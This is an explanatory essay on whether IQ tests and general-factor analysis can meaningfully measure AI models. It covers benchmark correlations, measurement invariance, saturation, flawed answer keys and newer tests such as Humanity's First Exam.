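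Researchers have several times found a large general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer himself found 90 per cent, but only 19 models had scores on all five of his benchmarks.

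These percentages depend on how strongly the scores correlate. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the largest factor (strictly, the first principal component) accounts for:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With five tests, an average correlation of 0.4, which is typical of people, gives 52 per cent. Krakauer's 90 per cent requires an average correlation of almost 0.88. So one benchmark score predicts a model's other scores better than one test result predicts a person's.

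Models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, which is evidence for treating models as generally stronger or weaker but doesn't explain why it happens. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14, because older children are taller and know more words, but the correlation nearly disappears among children who are all ten. Release date could have the same effect among models as age does among children. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which would produce a general factor even if the abilities had nothing else in common.

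Differences in model size could also produce a dominant factor in test scores. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor seemed to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It fitted the data better than the usual kind of factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared.

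A factor caused by model size can still be useful. If bigger models are better at nearly everything, a buyer who knows a model's score on one test can reasonably estimate its scores on others. The estimate is much less reliable for comparing two models of the same size and release date, or for a model whose developer has trained it heavily on one kind of puzzle.

It also matters which tests belong to the factor. Models' scores on Haznitrama and colleagues' picture matrices hardly correlated with their general benchmark average. The matrix scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, though only six models had results on both. If that pattern holds, models may well have a general factor, but a picture-based IQ test would be a poor way to measure it.

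Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had found general achievement, which is closer to the knowledge a person builds up through learning than to the ability to solve new problems. Their data predate reasoning models, whose results might differ.

Krakauer thinks the factor has weakened since then. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, as he acknowledges. Even if four models' scores on these benchmarks were unrelated, the first factor would account for about 60 per cent of the variation on average, because some correlation always arises by chance with so few models. Scores on several of his benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, which weakens correlations by itself. It's too early to say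 that models are becoming more specialised.

At the other extreme, *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims that a general factor in models has no causes in common with human g. It attributes the factor to causes such as correlations in the training data and sensitivity to prompt wording. The paper presents this as a theorem, but listing possible causes doesn't prove that none of them has a human counterpart, since people also learn from correlated material.

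### Equal scores from different processes

Even if models have a general ability, an IQ table may convert their answers into the wrong number. A test avoids this problem if it has what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to.

In simplified form, a raw score depends on ability like this:

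raw score = a + b × ability + luck

Ability here means the number of standard deviations above the human average. On an invented test where luck plays no part, a person of average ability gets 20 questions right (a = 20), and each standard deviation of ability adds 4 more (b = 4). A person two standard deviations above average therefore gets 28 right, which the publisher's table converts to an IQ of 130.

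Two models taking the same test could both get misleading IQs. One might have only average ability but, after practising on thousands of similar puzzles, get 8 more right than a person of the same ability would. It would also reach 28, an IQ of 130. The other might have ability two standard deviations above average but misread some of the pictures and get 8 fewer right as a result. It would score 20, an IQ of 100. The table is accurate for people, but it would put the first model's IQ 30 points too high and the second's 30 points too low, and nobody could detect either error from the scores alone.

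To check whether a test measures the same ability in the same way in people and models (measurement invariance), researchers would give the same questions to many of each and compare the results in three stages. They would first check whether the same questions group together in both, then whether each question is as strongly related to the underlying ability in models as in people, and then whether people and models of equal ability get the same average score on each question. A model's total score is comparable with human norms only if the test passes all three checks. No one seems to have published such a study of an IQ test.

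One obstacle is deciding what counts as a sample of models, because ten versions of GPT aren't independent test-takers the way ten strangers are. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) leaves out factor analysis for this reason. It cites two studies that tried factor analysis with personality tests. The factors in models' answers looked arbitrary and didn't match those found in people, so those tests failed at the first stage. Personality tests are very different from matrix puzzles, but the result is a reason not to assume that the structure found in people carries over to models.

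In a simpler comparison that is closer to IQ tests, Haznitrama and colleagues looked at whether models and people struggled with the same parts of the three tests they had adapted. Pairs of people typically agreed at 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people at 0.79 and GPT-5 at 0.72. The other eight models were near zero or negative, and some of them tended to do relatively well where people did badly and relatively badly where people did well.

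The result for the two strongest models is encouraging, and later models may have continued in that direction. But the same questions can be hard for models and people even if they solve them in different ways. For example, 48 + 37 is harder than 4 + 3 both for a child who counts on her fingers and for an adult who adds in his head.

### Claude Opus 4.6: an IQ of 82 and a 12-hour time horizon

Readers can also judge a score by what it predicts. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82 on the picture version of Mensa Norway's test, a score that about 88 per cent of people would beat. METR put the same model's time horizon at about 12 hours, or a day and a half of skilled work, mostly in software.

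If we read the model's picture score of 82 the way a psychologist would read a person's IQ, we badly mispredict what the model can do. Nobody would expect a person with that IQ to complete programming tasks as long as METR estimates the model can. The estimate is imprecise for tasks this long, but even a third of it would be half a day of professional programming.

Opus 4.6 scored 82 on the puzzles as diagrams and 130 on the same puzzles in words. The higher score is probably the better guide to its programming ability, because software tasks consist mainly of text. The 82 may accurately reflect how well the model reads diagrams. But an IQ is supposed to be useful without knowing what a task involves, and here you need to know that programming is mostly text before you can tell which score to trust.

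High scores can also mislead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index. The index may still have ranked them correctly, since a model can miss that standard and be the best of the six. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. That is one writer's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. IQ tests reveal little about this weakness because their instructions are always the same and every puzzle has one right answer.

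A proper test of prediction would compare many models from the same few months, because mixing older and newer models would produce the same misleading pattern as mixing children of different ages. It would also have to be separate from the factor analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the two kinds of check gave conflicting results on economic benchmarks for AI, so a neat factor does not guarantee useful predictions.

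### Questionnaires that failed to predict behaviour

Jung and colleagues ran this kind of check on tests of attitudes. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the answers with how the models behaved on realistic tasks. The models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates (sexism), recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race (racism), and gave advice on everyday dilemmas (morality).

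The questionnaire scores didn't match the models' behaviour. For sexism and racism, some correlations between the two were even negative, so a model that scored as less prejudiced could behave worse. Yet the scores had passed some of the usual checks. They were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the questions, and related questionnaires correlated with each other as expected.

This doesn't apply directly to IQ tests. On a questionnaire, models describe their views, and developers train them to reject openly sexist statements. Models can easily do that without changing how they write letters. Matrix puzzles test performance directly, so a model can't get 34 right by claiming to be good at them, although it could have memorised the answers.

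Two of the lessons do carry over. A test can be reliable in people and give stable results in models without predicting what the models do elsewhere, so someone has to check whether it does. Models' answers also became much less consistent when Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options, so anyone giving a multiple-choice IQ test should shuffle the options between runs and see whether the score changes.

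### Practice, efficiency and a familiar scale

François Chollet's objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is more fundamental. In his view, a test score measures skill, and a developer can buy skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Very roughly:

intelligence = skill on unfamiliar tasks ÷ (built-in knowledge + practice)

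If one system solves 30 of 35 puzzles after seeing ten examples and another does so after seeing a million, they have the same skill but very different intelligence. An IQ test score doesn't account for this difference in practice. That is acceptable for people, who come to the test with broadly similar amounts of practice, but not for models.

Learning efficiency is hard to measure because it depends on how much experience lies behind a skill. Even if developers published their training data, it wouldn't be obvious how to count a person's years of looking at shapes, or what evolution contributed before that. Many users just want to know how well a model does a familiar job, however much practice that took. Efficiency matters more for work that nobody has trained the model to do.

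In their 2012 reply to Detterman, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought the idea behind IQ tests was better than judging machines by a single feat like chess or *Jeopardy!*, but they wanted a test that didn't depend on how hard people find the questions. Their alternative sets the difficulty of a pattern by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can find that program, so testers have to approximate its length. A test like this also lacks the easy comparison with people that makes an IQ attractive.

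The main argument on the other side is that an IQ score lets readers compare a machine with people. Most benchmark results mean nothing to outsiders, who can't tell whether 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is brilliant or hopeless, but nearly everyone has some idea of what an IQ of 130 means. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a 2026 LessWrong post, defends a version of this approach that estimates how rare a person would have to be to match the machine, without settling what intelligence is. The post also links to an opposing piece, Gabriel Alfour's *There is no IQ for AI*, which argues that AI has no coherent IQ or general factor and that thinking in those terms distorts debates about safety.

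The IQ scale is a reasonable way to describe how a model has performed on a test. "It got as many of these puzzles right as one person in 120" is true and easy to understand. But readers also know what an IQ of 136 implies about a person's other abilities, and they will assume the same about the model unless someone tells them not to.

### When everyone gets full marks

A test stops ranking models reliably once the best ones score close to its maximum. Krakauer measures this by the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. Three models scoring 60, 75 and 90 per cent have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is wide enough for their ranking to be informative, but for scores of 97, 98 and 99 per cent it is only 1 point. On a 35-question test, chance alone shifts the score of a model at 97 per cent by about 3 points, so the ranking of the second group would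 be mostly noise.

When AI tools score near the top of a human test, small technical problems can decide which comes first. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which a reporter gave three AI tools the 74 English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 right. The free version of Perplexity got 71. It answered one question wrong and left two blank, reporting that it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph in the PDFs. A different file format might have raised its score to 73. Claude had similar trouble with garbled formulas, but it converted the pages to images and used code to check two answers. The exam ranks Korean school-leavers well enough, but among these tools it partly measured the ability to read the files.

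Mistakes in the answer key become important too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would therefore score about 84 per cent on those questions. A model that scored 95 per cent would have to reproduce some of the exam's mistakes, which would suggest that it had seen the answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers and concluded that leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation and some evaluations were broken.

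Selecting exam questions that AI models fail raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Humanity's Last Exam excluded every question that a leading model answered correctly in testing, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). A question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 70 per cent of the rest. The filter removes about 66 sound questions and keeps the other 29, along with all 5 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5 per cent to about 15.

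By spring 2026, the record on Mensa Norway's test was within half a question of the maximum. If one of the 35 puzzles has a second defensible answer, a model that gives that answer loses about 3 IQ points, which is more than the gap between the record and the maximum.

A perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. A model that gets 35 out of 35 probably solves at least 92 per cent of puzzles like these (with 95 per cent confidence), but the test can't show whether another model with full marks is any better. *The Catastrophic Paradox* describes eight models that all got full marks on the same 50 questions. The obvious explanation is that the questions were too easy for them. The paper calls the exercise "measurement theatre" and calculates that the result would happen by chance about once in 10 to the power of 120 attempts, but this assumes that each model had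 only a 50 per cent chance of getting each question right.

### New questions

The simplest fix is to keep the test but replace its questions. Private questions, like those in TrackingAI's offline test, guard against memorised answers, and new versions of existing questions show whether a model can still solve a problem when its superficial details change. A person who can solve an arithmetic problem can still solve it with different names, but Kearns cites several studies in which such trivial changes drastically shifted models' scores.

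Neither repair raises the test's ceiling, so a model that really can solve every standard matrix puzzle will also get full marks on new ones. To rank such models, test makers need puzzles with harder rules. They then need new norms from people who may be unable to solve most of the questions.

### Counting how rare a person would have to be

The LessWrong post gets around the shortage of norms by using mathematics competitions, which publish their results. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, so if six of them reach a given level, its rarity is about one in 680,000. The post then uses the bell curve to convert that rarity into an IQ-style number.

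| Level | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math IQ" | First AI system to reach it, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying to take the AIME, a national contest | About 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| Place in the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| Olympiad gold medal | About 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
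| Perfect Olympiad score | About 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu (2026) |

The scale extends far beyond 145 and is based on counts of real people. Even large errors in those counts change the scores surprisingly little. For example, most young Americans never enter a mathematics contest, so perhaps ten times as many could have reached the Olympiad team's standard with the right training. Counting them would lower the team's score only from 170 to about 163.

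Other problems are harder to fix. The United States sends six people to the Olympiad every year because the rules allow six, so that number would stay the same if the whole country became twice as good at mathematics. The figure for perfect scores is based on only about one American every two years. The scale also covers only one subject. If contest results correlate with g at 0.6, again an invented figure, people with a "Math IQ" of 177 would have an average g equivalent to about 146, which is exceptional but far more common than one in 8 million. A model's abilities are much more uneven than a person's, so its "Math IQ" is an even weaker guide to anything except contest mathematics.

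AI scores have also already reached this scale's maximum of 42. The post's author expects comparisons with people to stop being useful soon, and passes on a friend's suggestion that the AI write the test instead. Under this proposal, the system is superhuman if human experts with all their usual tools can't answer its questions but can easily check the answers once they see them.

Commenters found a flaw in this. A hash function scrambles a number and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can pick a secret number, publish its hash and ask for the original. No expert will find the number, yet everyone can check the answer, and even a school computer could generate the problem. The author's own version excludes the hash because it requires that another AI be able to solve the problem.

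### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's new test instead measures whether models can get easy things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions in text and pictures, arranged in families of four close variants. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

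Each exam question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong. The researchers also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Because this rule selects for failures, the exam exaggerates how often models fail at simple things in general.

Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models and scored them in several ways:

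| Measure | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right answers on a single attempt | 96–98% |
| Families in which the model succeeds at least once | 100% |
| Families in which the model succeeds consistently | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

The weakest model's strict score was 18.6 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

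Some of this gap comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The strict score of the best models is therefore roughly what you would expect from their ordinary accuracy, and it isn't evidence of a separate kind of failure. It is still the more useful number for anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, because a model with a 3 per cent error rate that does the same job a hundred times a day will make about three mistakes a day.

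Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the remaining wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. This fits the history of the picture versions of IQ tests, where reading the image was for a long time harder than finding the rule. A model could therefore reach the maximum score on Mensa Norway's picture test and still miscount objects such as coffee mugs.

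Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of the questions, to limit contamination. Even so, the exam may not stay difficult for long. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models had improved significantly on it over the previous six months. Google invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with a deadline of 15 December 2026.
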